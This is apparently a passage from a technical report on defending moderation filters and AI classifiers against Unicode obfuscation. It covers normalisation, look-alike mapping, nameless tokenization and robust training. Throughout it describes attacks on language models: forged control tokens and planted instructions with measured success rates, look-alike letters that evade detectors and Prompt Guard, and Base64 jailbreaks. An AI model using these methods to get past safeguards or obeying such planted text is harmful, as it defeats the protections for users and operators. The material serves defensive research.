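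Even so, the case is good evidence for using several kinds of check. Two checks that each miss one bad message in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if both miss the same messages. An invisible character in the word "funding" does not change who sent an email or where its links lead, so it has little effect on checks of the sender and links. Two classifiers that use the same tokens are much more likely to fail together. A chatbot operator has fewer independent checks, because a prompt typed into a text box has no sending domain and often no links, so more depends on reading the text correctly.

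Tag characters are so rare in ordinary email that Microsoft regards their presence, except in the three flags, as a strong warning sign. A filter could not treat the zero-width non-joiner the same way, because Persian writers use it all the time.

### Normalising one word

Suppose a message contains the word "invoice" with a full-width n, a zero-width space after the v, and a Cyrillic o. A person would probably notice only that the n is a little wide.

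The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) sets out the two kinds of equivalence that normalisation relies on. Two sequences are canonically equivalent if they encode the same character and should always look the same, like the two encodings of ä. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and links variants that may look or behave differently, such as a full-width n and an ordinary one, or a superscript 9 and a plain 9.

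Unicode has four normal forms. NFC and NFD remove only canonical differences, while NFKC and NFKD also remove compatibility differences. The forms ending in D split accented letters into a letter and a mark, and those ending in C join the two wherever the standard allows it. A filter usually needs NFKC or NFKD. *Normalize strings before validating them*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends NFKC because it is often the most suitable form for checking input.

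To convert text to NFKC, a program replaces every character that has a listed equivalent, and repeats this until nothing changes. It then puts combining marks into a fixed order and joins letters with their marks. The table shows how this changes the altered "invoice", and what two further steps add.

| Step | Text afterwards | Code points | Bytes in UTF-8 | Equal to "invoice"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
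| None | i, full-width n, v, zero-width space, Cyrillic о, i, c, e | 8 | 13 | No |
| NFKC | i, n, v, zero-width space, Cyrillic о, i, c, e | 8 | 11 | No |
| Delete invisible characters | i, n, v, Cyrillic о, i, c, e | 7 | 8 | No |
| Map look-alikes | i, n, v, o, i, c, e | 7 | 7 | Yes |

NFKC alone undoes only one of the three changes. It replaces the full-width n because Unicode lists it as a variant of the ordinary n. It leaves the zero-width space, which is not a variant of anything, and the Cyrillic о, which is a different letter from the Latin o.

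The next step deletes every character that Unicode marks as "default ignorable", which means that software that does not support the character should display nothing for it. The word now looks correct and has the right number of letters, but an exact comparison still fails because the о is Cyrillic.

The last step uses the look-alike table of Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026). For each character in the table, the standard gives a prototype, a character or short sequence that represents everything with roughly that shape. The prototype of the Cyrillic о is the Latin o, and that of the joined letter œ is the pair o and e. The standard combines this mapping with the removal of invisible characters in a procedure whose result it calls a skeleton. Written as a formula, the skeleton of a string X is

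skeleton(X) = NFD(P(D(NFD(X)))),

where D deletes the default-ignorable characters and P replaces each remaining character with its prototype. Two strings X and Y are confusable if skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y). For text that may run from right to left, the procedure first puts the characters into the order in which a screen would show them, which deals with many of the tricks that direction controls make possible.

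The look-alike mapping catches many characters that NFKC misses. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the developer paultendo examined the roughly 1,400 entries in an earlier version of the table that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC already handled 766 of these and converted 31 to a different character from the one in the table. Only the look-alike mapping caught the other 605.

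Converting text to a skeleton can change ordinary characters as well as disguised ones. The table maps both the capital I and the digit 1 to a small l, so the skeleton of "Invoice 11" is "lnvoice ll". A filter therefore has to convert the words on its list to skeletons too before comparing them with the skeleton of the text. The Unicode Consortium warns that skeletons are not meant for display and can change between versions of Unicode, so a filter that stores them has to recalculate them after every update.

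A filter can also flag suspicious words instead of repairing them, by checking whether a word mixes scripts. Let A(c) be the set of scripts in which the character c occurs, with digits and common punctuation counting as part of every script. For a word with characters c₁, …, cₙ, the filter computes

A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ).

If the result is empty, no single script contains all the characters. The altered "invoice" fails this test because its о is Cyrillic and the other letters are Latin.

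The test misses any word written entirely in look-alikes from one other script. The standard's example is "scope", which a sender can write using only Cyrillic letters. Flagging every word that has such a double would also flag many ordinary Latin and Cyrillic words. The standard suggests using context. For example, a Cyrillic string that resembles "circle" is suspicious in a domain name that ends in ".com" but not in one with a Cyrillic ending. A message filter could similarly compare each word's script with that of the surrounding sentence.

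These steps don't correct misspellings, remove ordinary spaces typed inside a word, or detect text in Base64 or a cipher. The look-alike table is also based on judgements about shape, so it can omit characters that a person may read as a certain letter.

### The order of the steps

NFKC should come before the look-alike mapping because the two disagree on 31 characters, and applying the mapping first can produce the wrong letter. For example, NFKC turns the long s (ſ) into s because it is a form of that letter, while the look-alike table turns it into f because of its shape. If a sender writes "Invoice" with a bold mathematical capital I, NFKC produces an ordinary I, and lowercasing the text then gives "invoice". If the look-alike mapping runs first, the bold I becomes a lowercase l, and the filter gets "lnvoice", which is not on its list.

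Converting all text to lowercase can hide some look-alikes. A sender may write "lnvoice" with a lowercase L because it looks like "Invoice" in many fonts. A filter that compares only lowercase text will miss this, but it can catch the word by adding a second comparison that keeps the capitals, since "lnvoice" and "Invoice" have the same skeleton.

A single pass of NFKC is also not always enough. If an invisible character stands between an e and a combining accent, normalisation cannot join the two into é. Deleting the invisible character leaves the letter and accent adjacent but still separate, so the filter has to normalise again. The Unicode Consortium points out that joining two normalised strings does not always give a normalised string either, because the second may begin with a mark that belongs to the last letter of the first. A service that builds a prompt out of a question and several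 retrieved documents should normalise the finished prompt, even if it has already cleaned each part.

The most important rule about order is that nothing may change the text after the filter checks it. SEI's *Perform any string modifications before validation* illustrates this with the string "deXlete", where X stands for a code point that will never represent a character. A filter that looks for "delete" lets the string through. A later program then removes the X as meaningless, which restores the forbidden word. The example comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations*, which has not been maintained since 2014, but the current Unicode Standard still advises against simply deleting such code points.

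MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general mistake of checking input before converting it to the form that the application uses internally. In its example, a program checks that a file path starts with a permitted folder and only then works out where the path leads. A path that starts with that folder and then goes up one level passes the check but leads outside the folder. MITRE recommends converting input before checking it and never decoding the same input twice, because a second decoding could produce dangerous text that was not there during the check.

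SEI recommends replacing such code points with a visible replacement character instead of deleting them, so that the two halves of a word cannot join unnoticed. Microsoft's advice on the phishing campaign allows deletion if it happens before the filter searches for keywords. Both approaches are sound as long as the check comes last. Deletion is more useful for a keyword filter because it restores the word the filter is searching for, whereas a replacement character would leave "funding" split in two.

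The check must also apply to the text the reader gets. If a service cleans a copy for its filter and passes the original to the model, it preserves the user's text exactly, but the filter and the model read different strings, and obfuscation depends on that difference. Giving both the cleaned text is safer, provided that cleaning does not destroy anything the user needs.

### What cleaning damages

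Normalisation can change what a text means. Under NFKC, "1¼ cups" becomes "11/4 cups", because the fraction turns into ordinary digits and a slash, and 2⁹ becomes 29. A recipe or formula can come out wrong without looking damaged, and a model that answers questions about the cleaned text will get the wrong number. The Unicode Consortium says that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". It compares them to converting everything to capitals, which is useful for comparing strings but not always appropriate as a change to the text itself.

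All four Unicode normal forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so an operator who tested a cleaning step only on plain English messages would not see the damage. NFC would do less damage to the text that goes to the model, but it keeps full-width letters and other variants, which the filter still has to handle.

Deleting invisible characters can change what text means or how it looks. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* gives a Persian example in which the same six letters mean "a letter" with a zero-width non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, the first syllable of Sri Lanka's name takes an unacceptable shape without a joiner. The Welsh, English and Scottish flag emoji all become a plain black flag without their tag characters. Some rare characters separate a word from a note about it, such as a pronunciation guide. The Unicode Consortium warns that if a program deletes these separators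 but keeps the note, the text can become unreadable or even take on the opposite meaning.

A more careful filter deletes invisible characters only where they have no legitimate function. Unicode Technical Standard 39 sets out where joiners and non-joiners are allowed. A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian, and either character may follow the sign that many Indian scripts use to suppress a vowel. Neither context can occur in "invoice", so a filter can remove a joiner there without loss. These characters are rare enough that the extra test should take almost no time. The rules still allow many sequences in Tamil that look the same with and without the joiner. The Unicode Consortium also wrote them for identifiers such as user names and domain names, so an operator would have to test them on running text.

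Look-alike mapping causes the most damage if a program uses its result in place of the original text. In computer code, the variable names x1 and xl would become the same name, and a Russian sentence would turn into a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. The mapping is safe for comparison, because the filter can discard the skeleton afterwards. A reasonable arrangement is to give the model lightly cleaned text, without hidden messages and stray invisible characters, and to run the filter on that text, its NFKC form and its skeleton. The model may still interpret a look-alike differently from the filter, but the filter will have checked all the text that the model receives.

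### Cleaning compared with a guarantee

Cleaning depends on a list of things to remove, which may be incomplete. A different design makes the list unnecessary for one kind of harmful text, which imitates a chat model's control tokens. The model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of tokens, in which control tokens mark where the operator's instructions end, where the user's message begins, and which parts are results from tools such as a search engine. Each control token has a written form, which is public for open models. If a user or a web page includes that written form, the tokenizer may convert it into the real control token, and the model then cannot distinguish the forged boundary from a genuine one.

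In *Nameless Tokenization*, Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) tested how many models let text in a user's message produce a control token. They took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models from a public site and kept the 256 that had a chat format, had control tokens and loaded without running extra code. All 256 allowed it. The usual remedy is a setting that stops the tokenizer from recognising special tokens in text, but users could still forge control tokens in 56.6% of the tokenizers with it switched on. The setting affects only tokens that a model's developers have labelled as special, and 56.2% of the models had at least one control token without that label. These unlabelled tokens were mostly markers for tool calls and for the model's reasoning, which matter a great deal in systems where a model acts by itself. The setting worked for all the tokenizers from Meta, Google and OpenAI,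 but failed for 85% of those from the Qwen family.

Their alternative uses two separate routes into the model. A tokenizer normally looks for control tokens in a table before it splits the rest of the text. Yang, Jang and Lim empty this table in the tokenizer that handles messages, so no string can produce a control token there. The program that assembles the conversation inserts the control tokens directly as numbers. If C is the set of control tokens and E the tokenizer for messages, then

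E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t.

This holds for every possible text, including spellings nobody has thought of. They also tested 16,415 altered copies of the markers, with changes such as invisible characters and full-width letters. Without a defence, 27.3% of these produced a control token somewhere in the sequence, compared with 5.1% with the usual setting and none with the new method. Filters that searched for the exact markers also blocked all of them, so the new method was no better at blocking on this test. However, it doesn't need a list that someone has to keep up to date, and it leaves the text unchanged.

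To measure the second advantage, they asked five models to copy, inspect or edit short passages that contained the model's own markers, as a programmer might when reading a log file. They compared the new method with deleting the markers, replacing them with a placeholder, and "escaping" them (rewriting them in full-width look-alikes). They also added a planted instruction to ordinary tasks and recorded how often the models followed it. The table gives percentages averaged over the models, except that the figures for forged tool results cover only the two models whose format has a place for tool results.

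| Treatment of markers in messages | Correct on text with markers | Obeyed plain instruction | Obeyed after near-copy of a marker | Obeyed after forged user turn | Obeyed after forged system turn | Obeyed after forged tool result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 62.5 | 93.0 | 99.9 | 46.9 | 33.1 |
| Delete | 2.2 | 62.2 | 93.0 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 34.0 |
| Placeholder | 23.0 | 62.2 | 93.0 | 77.8 | 61.8 | 64.4 |
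| Escape | 24.1 | 62.3 | 93.0 | 94.7 | 59.7 | 23.8 |
| Nameless tokenization | 59.9 | 62.4 | 93.0 | 92.8 | 68.0 | 7.4 |

On text with markers, nameless tokenization was far better than any kind of cleaning. Deletion scored only 2.2%, because a model cannot copy or count deleted markers. The models also did badly without any treatment, since writing out one of their own markers can end the answer. On ordinary tasks without markers, accuracy was nearly the same under all five treatments. As the rules on order imply, escaping can also be undone if any later program applies NFKC, which would turn the full-width characters back into real markers.

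Nameless tokenization guarantees that a message cannot contain a control token, but not that a model will ignore text that looks like one. The method did nothing against a planted instruction in plain language or against near-copies of the markers. A forged user turn still worked 92.8% of the time, compared with 74.6% with deletion. The success rate of a forged system turn, which imitates the operator's instructions, rose from 46.9% to 68.0% under nameless tokenization. The marker no longer opens a separate turn, so the forged text stays inside the user's message, where models were more likely to act on it. The method also cannot protect a service that accepts token numbers directly from its users.

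Nameless tokenization was more useful in combination with another defence. When Yang, Jang and Lim added a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, a plain planted instruction worked only 4.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B and never on Ministral-3-8B, but a forged user turn still worked 98.3% and 99.0% of the time, respectively. Adding nameless tokenization reduced these rates to 50.0% and 23.3%, though deleting the markers reduced them further, to 45.3% and 0.7%. On Qwen3.8-27B, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of a forged tool result from 53.4% to 0.7%, while deletion barely changed it. These figures come from five models, three simple tasks and short planted instructions, so they are better evidence of how the defences compare than of the risk in any particular product. A service whose users never need to see control markers might reasonably delete them and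 also use nameless tokenization, but a coding assistant that has to read logs and chat templates would lose too much by deleting them.

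## Classifiers that depend on their tokenizer, and how to make them sturdier

Cleaning cannot restore a letter that someone left out, so some damaged text always reaches the classifier. The classifier is often a small BERT-type model, with tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, and it can miss a word that any person would recognise. Retraining on damaged text helps, but how much depends on the kinds of damage that text contains.

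### How a classifier loses a word

The failure is easiest to follow in a very simple classifier that stores one weight per token and adds the weights up. If b is a starting value and w(t) the weight of token t, the score s of a text and the probability p that it is spam are

s = b + w(t₁) + w(t₂) + … + w(tₘ) and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose training produced b = −3, a weight of 2.5 for "lottery", 2.0 for "winner", and roughly zero for everything else. A message containing both words then has a score of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82, so a filter that blocks at 0.5 stops it.

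If the sender misspells "lottery", the tokenizer produces several fragments instead of the familiar token. The same fragments occur in many harmless words, so training left their weights close to zero. If those weights add up to 0.1, the score falls to −0.9 and the probability to 0.29, and the filter lets the message through. The effect is the same if a WordPiece tokenizer replaces the whole word with its "unknown" token, which doesn't identify the original word.

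BERT-type classifiers are less crude because they can use the rest of the sentence. In principle they could also reassemble a word from its fragments, as large language models do, but they have far fewer parameters.

*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) measured this kind of damage in nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can compare meanings. The models have 23 to 335 million parameters and are similar to filters in size and construction, though they are not filters themselves. On a test of sentence similarity, they kept 87 to 89% of their normal score when 10% of the words were missing, but only 51 to 63% when 10% of the characters were replaced with random ones.

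That comparison overstates the effect of character noise. If 10% of characters are wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵), so the noise affects about four times as many words as deleting 10% of them. The gap per edit is smaller, with a changed character altering 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and a deleted word 1.0 to 1.7. Still, changing a character disturbs the token sequence more than deleting the whole word, even though a person can easily read through the changed character.

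Comparing models gives better evidence that the tokenizer matters. Under character noise, the nine models varied by 14.2% on average (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Among models that shared a tokenizer, the figure was 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another. When Tao and colleagues concentrated the same amount of noise in longer runs of characters, it broke up fewer words, and the variation between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. But the number of changed tokens doesn't fully explain the effect of an edit, since a word edit shifted a model's representation of the sentence about three times as much as a character edit that changed the same number of tokens.

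Altıntaş and colleagues found a related pattern in language models. Tokenizers that keep words whole tended to be more vulnerable to typos than those that split words into small pieces, because a wrong letter changes the tokens less when the word is already split.

### Look-alikes in AI-written text

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a classifier that detects AI-written text using RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They replaced some of the letters in machine-written English texts with look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic а, and counted how many texts the detector then classified as human-written.

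| Letters replaced | Average replacements per text | Texts missed | Average score (1 = machine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

The altered letters caused the misses, because nothing else in the texts changed. Mapping the look-alikes back to Latin letters before tokenization cut the misses at 20% from 41% to 2%, while NFKC had no effect, as expected for letters from another script. Creanga and Dinu attribute the misses to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the likelier explanation here, because RoBERTa's tokenizer works on bytes and can represent any character.

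The paper does not explain why the misses level off at 41%. The detector may label almost any unfamiliar text as machine-generated, in which case many texts would keep that label however badly their letters were damaged. At its usual threshold of 0.5, it also labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-generated. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed these false positives but reduced the share of machine-written texts it caught from 98.5% to 1.2%.

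One detector is enough to show that a classifier with nearly perfect scores on clean text can fail on text that looks unchanged, but not how often other classifiers fail. Detecting AI writing is also unusual because the evidence seems to be spread over the whole text. Creanga and Dinu tried replacing single words in 50 samples and found no useful replacement in 49. A filter for fraud or threats may depend on a handful of words, so a few altered letters in the right place could matter more than 60 scattered ones.

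*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this in Chinese. It tested 12 large models as moderators on harmful and harmless texts with altered characters. Altering only the words that decided a text's label hurt performance more than altering only the rest. On average, the alterations made the models miss harmful text 6.1 percentage points more often and flag harmless text 4.7 points more often. The languages and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the RoBERTa test, but the results suggest that such changes weaken large moderators without making them fail completely.

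### Does the type of tokenizer matter?

Changing a classifier's tokenizer may not be enough to protect it from altered text. In *The TokenBreak Attack*, a study for the security company HiddenLayer, Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025) tested nine classifiers. Those with BPE or WordPiece tokenizers were vulnerable to small changes in words, while those with Unigram tokenizers were not, so the paper recommended Unigram. But *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025), published the same month, reported that a classifier whose Unigram tokenizer removes spaces before splitting the text also misclassified altered prompts, though Chester could not guarantee that the model behind the classifier would always interpret them correctly.

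These results do not contradict each other. With BPE or WordPiece, one extra letter can change every piece that follows. Unigram compares whole sequences of pieces and picks the most probable, so it may keep a familiar word intact beside a stray letter. That protects against some alterations, but the most probable sequence can still be the wrong one. Comparing the nine classifiers also can't isolate the tokenizer's effect, because tokenizer type usually goes with model family, and families differ in architecture and training too.

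Unigram has no obvious advantage against random noise either. Tao and colleagues found that character edits changed the token sequence most with SentencePiece tokenizers and least with byte-level BPE. SentencePiece can run either Unigram or BPE, so this result doesn't isolate Unigram's effect, but it is reason to doubt that one type of tokenizer is safest against every kind of damage.

The classifier in Chester's test was Llama Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025 to detect jailbreaks and prompt injection. It comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's model card (2025), its modified tokenizer is meant to resist inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. Removing all spaces handles a space typed inside a word, but it also removes the boundaries between words, so a token can start in one word and end in the next.

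On Meta's private benchmark, the new version's larger model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta credits this gain to a new loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), which penalises overconfident mistakes on harmless prompts. It gives no results for the tokenizer change alone, so that change's contribution is unknown. Meta also warns in the model card that attackers may develop methods to get past the classifier.

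Prompt Guard 2 processes at most 512 tokens at a time. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and checking each one. Splitting matters more for obfuscated text because broken-up words take more tokens, so checking only the first 512 would cover less of the message than it would if the text were clean.

### Training on many splits of the same text

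Stochastic tokenization trains a classifier on fragments by splitting the same text differently each time. The vocabulary stays the same, and the model runs no slower after training because the tokenizer can go back to its canonical splits.

The best-known method, BPE-dropout, runs the usual merges but skips each one with probability p. With p = 0, it produces the canonical tokenization. A higher p leaves more small pieces, but the number varies widely between runs. When Steger and colleagues repeatedly tokenized one sentence with p = 0.5, they got between 6 and 44 extra splits, with an average of 22.

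StochasTok gives more direct control. Its procedure has four steps:

1. Tokenize the text normally, which gives m tokens.
2. Pick one of the tokens at random.
3. Replace it with a random pair of vocabulary tokens that together spell it, if there is such a pair.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the resulting sequence until there have been αm rounds.

With α = 0.5, a text of 100 tokens gets up to 50 extra splits. The procedure makes some tokenizations more likely than others. Suppose the first round leaves two tokens, one that can be split in one way and one that can be split in four. StochasTok picks each token with probability 1/2, so the first token's only split has probability 1/2 and each of the second token's four splits has probability 1/8. A uniform choice among the five splits would give each 1/5.

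StochasTok also can't reach every tokenization. In the earlier example, the shorter pieces of "revolution" are re, ol, ution and the single letters, and no two of them join to spell the word. StochasTok therefore can't make its first split, although the word has eight non-canonical tokenizations.

Steger and colleagues designed two replacements. StochasTok-Uni first decides how many splits each token gets, using the same distribution as StochasTok, then chooses uniformly among the ways to split that token into the required number of pieces. With the small vocabulary above, "revolution" can be split into five pieces in two ways, (r, e, v, ol, ution) and (re, v, o, l, ution), so each has a probability of 1/2. Uniform-K fixes only the total number of splits and chooses uniformly over the whole text, which lets tokens cross the original token boundaries. A third option, Uniform, draws from every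 possible tokenization and produces many more fragments.

#### Random splits

In their main experiment, Steger and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters, by training it further on questions about letters, such as which of four words contains the most b's. They then tested each version on text in its canonical tokenization and on tokenizations drawn uniformly from all possible ones.

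| Splits used in fine-tuning | α | Accuracy on canonical text | Change on random tokenizations, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | −0.1 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |
| Uniform | – | 92.8% | +6.0 |

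With normal fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 64.2%. Moderate variation in training removed almost all of this loss, with little or no drop in accuracy on canonical text. The improvement under Uniform probably comes from the task, because a model can count letters more easily when it receives many of them as separate tokens. A filter has to identify what a message is about, so it would not gain in the same way.

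#### The worst split

Random splits are a mild test, since an attacker would look for the most damaging one. Steger and colleagues therefore searched for damaging tokenizations of each question. The normally fine-tuned model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while the best version trained with Uniform-K still scored 69.6%. Training on varied splits helped a great deal, but the Uniform-K model, which had lost almost nothing on random splits, still lost about a quarter of its accuracy in the worst case.

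The uniform methods seem to do better here because they cover more tokenizations, not because they sample them evenly. In a separate comparison, methods that covered more tokenizations held up better when the search was wider or began from a random split. Sampling more evenly without covering more tokenizations brought no significant gain. A defender probably gains more by adding missing kinds of damage to the training text than by balancing the kinds already there.

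#### Pre-training and examples in the prompt

Varying the splits only in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, gave modest protection. Steger and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model from scratch and tested it on CUTE, a set of spelling tasks. With canonical splits throughout, it scored 62% normally and 7% in the worst case. With heavily varied splits in pre-training and canonical ones in fine-tuning, it scored 79% and 21%. With varied splits in both stages, the best version scored 86% and 71%.

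Pre-training this way raised the model's perplexity on canonical text from 29.8 to 53.1 and lowered it on heavily split text from 474.7 to 30.3. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning can avoid much of this trade-off, because the developer can vary the splits in the question and still train the model to answer in canonical tokens.

Someone who can't retrain a model can put oddly split examples in its prompt. With ten solved examples in canonical form, an 8-billion-parameter Llama answered 83.9% of the letter questions correctly on canonical text and 70.3% on random tokenizations. With examples split by the Uniform method, those scores were 85.0% and 81.7%. The worst-case score rose from 18.8% to about 50% with five examples from any of the other three methods. The gains on general knowledge and reasoning questions were much smaller,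 and on one set of common-sense questions the Uniform examples lowered accuracy on canonical text from 68.3% to 62.3%.

#### What the theorem assumes

Steger and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a change of tokenization can affect a model. If the change involves at most k tokens, the largest resulting change in the model's output, averaged over texts, is no greater than

γ = √2 ‖W‖ (d / (d − 1))² C₁C₂ √k.

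Here W is the table of numbers the model stores for its tokens, d is how many numbers each token gets, and C₁ and C₂ depend on the size of the weights in the rest of the model. A smaller limit γ means a stronger guarantee. Since γ grows with √k, changing four times as many tokens doubles it.

The proof covers a model with a single layer, whereas real ones have many. It assumes that the numbers representing the tokens stay within fixed bounds and that the model's activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, meaning their output never changes by more than their input does. It also treats a new split as replacing up to k tokens in fixed positions, but splitting a token makes the sequence longer and moves everything after it.

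More importantly for a defender, the formula has no term for how the model was trained. Stochastic tokenization can lower γ only if it leads to smaller weights, and the theorem does not prove that it does. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. One experiment directly measured how far apart a model's hidden states are when the same common word is split into tokens in different ways. Stochastic fine-tuning brought the states closer together, especially in the later layers, but canonical fine-tuning did not.

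#### From split text to misspelled text

All these tests leave the text itself unchanged, so the method is useful for a filter behind a text box only if training on fragments of correctly spelled words also helps with misspelled ones. There is some reason to expect this, because a typo also breaks a word into fragments. But the fragments of "lottery" always spell "lottery" correctly, so splitting never shows a model the word with a missing t or a Cyrillic о.

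Steger and colleagues ran only one test on text that was really altered, using the 50-million-parameter model and the TokSuite benchmark, and the results were mixed. With canonical splits at test time, stochastic pre-training slightly lowered overall accuracy, from 37.5% to 36.2%. It raised accuracy on keyboard errors from 29.3% to 41.5% and lowered it on contractions from 58.5% to 41.5%. These groups of questions are small. The keyboard-error figures match 12 and 17 right answers out of 41, so the apparent gain may come from five questions. A convincing test would involve training a real filter this way and measuring both misses and false positives on misspelled messages.

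### Training on altered text

The more direct remedy is to include the alterations in the training text. Tao and colleagues trained two versions of BERT to place sentences with similar meanings close together. For one version, half of the training pairs matched a clean sentence with a copy containing character noise. With 10% of the characters wrong, that version kept 59% of its normal score, compared with 52% for the other, though it scored slightly lower on clean text. Training on character noise helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard errors helped just as much against character noise and also kept the model robust to missing words.

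They saw larger gains in some language models they trained to classify text. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters became 19% more accurate at judging the tone of film reviews when 30% of the characters were wrong, but only 5% more accurate when 10% were. Its accuracy on clean text did not change.

Other classifiers have lost more accuracy on normal text in exchange for the same protection. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) tests a BERT classifier of toxic comments on texts altered to fool it, though not necessarily at the character level. The original classifier got 94.9% of normal comments right and none of the altered ones. After training on three clean texts for every altered one, it got 65.8% of the altered texts right, but its accuracy on normal comments fell to 88.7%. Switching off two of the original classifier's attention heads, without any retraining, gave 66.0%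 accuracy on altered texts and 94.7% on normal comments. On a second collection of texts, training on altered text worked best, so an operator would have to try both methods on their own data.

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained a Polish safety classifier with 124 million parameters on text with typos, look-alikes, digits in place of letters and changes to accents. Its scores on clean validation text were practically the same whether or not it was trained on these alterations. Even after this training, undoing common alterations before classification raised its score on altered text by 6.9 points and prevented two-thirds of the verdict changes the alterations caused. Words split into pieces remained a problem. Górski and colleagues call this test of the clean-up step partly a closed loop, and such a step will naturally look good against the alterations it was built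 to undo.

Their work also shows how easily a classifier can appear robust. They first tuned one classifier's thresholds on a set of harmful prompts, 97% of which concerned crime. It then did well on that set but flagged every harmless text as crime. After they tuned it again on a balanced set, it flagged 5.5% of harmless texts, and its score on the harmful prompts fell from 0.700 to 0.496. (The score is F1 averaged over categories. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts that are caught.) A test using only altered harmful messages would have favoured the first version, which was useless.

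*ReCAST* (2026) trains a small model to repair obfuscated text as well as classify it. It deals with Chinese text messages, where senders exploit features of the writing system to disguise fraud. The small model first learns from large language models how to find the altered part, name the type of alteration and write out the original text. The resulting classifier was substantially better on obfuscated messages than classifiers trained directly, and took about as long per message. If this holds for other languages, an operator could get some of a large model's ability to read altered text without running a large model on every message.

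A related method trains a classifier to give the same verdict on different versions of a text. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, applied it to six models that judge chatbots' answers, using paraphrases in place of misspellings. For n versions of an answer with safety scores p₁, …, pₙ, training reduces the average distance to a common target p̂:

L = (|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n.

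Using the mean of the scores as p̂ made verdicts very consistent, but pushed them towards "safe" and lowered accuracy. Consistency alone is not enough, because a classifier that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose p̂ according to how the scores were distributed, usually leaning towards the less safe end. For the larger Llama Guard model, this cut the average rate at which a paraphrase reversed the verdict from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Misspelled copies could replace paraphrases in the same formula without new labels, but Pinneri and Louizos did not try this.

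### Models that read characters or bytes

A model can also avoid multi-letter tokens altogether by reading single bytes. If someone replaces the a in "bank" with a Cyrillic а, the model still receives b, n and k unchanged, with two unfamiliar bytes in place of the a. The substitution doesn't change how the rest of the word is split.

Tao and colleagues tested this by giving CANINE, a model that reads characters, the same training as three models with ordinary tokenizers, including BERT and RoBERTa. With 10% of the characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its normal score and the others kept 49 to 55%. With 10% of the words missing, all four kept 85 to 90%, so CANINE's advantage did not extend to missing words. Its lead over BERT on wrong characters was also larger than the seven points that BERT gained from noisy training pairs, although the two experiments used different training recipes.

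The main drawback of byte-level models is that they need more computation. English text has about four characters per ordinary token, so a byte-level model must process a sequence roughly four times as long, and a limit of 512 units would cover fewer than 100 words. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) notes that byte-level language models still consistently train less efficiently and perform worse than those with ordinary tokenizers. This may be less of a problem for a short-message filter than for a chatbot.

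Character-level input also doesn't show which characters look alike. CANINE treats the Cyrillic а and the Latin a as different characters. Unless its training text contained both, the look-alike is as hard for it to recognise as the random replacements used in the test. Mapping look-alikes to a common form before classification takes less work than teaching a model every pair, and it works with any tokenizer.

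## What the evidence on obfuscated jailbreaks shows

A harmful request that gets past a classifier still reaches a model that developers have trained to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to defeat that training, and altered text can serve as one. The usual explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which calls it mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read from an enormous and varied collection of text, but it learns what to refuse from a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. It may therefore learn to read Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols, without any training to refuse harmful requests written in it. The model can then follow such a request, but its safety training may not apply.

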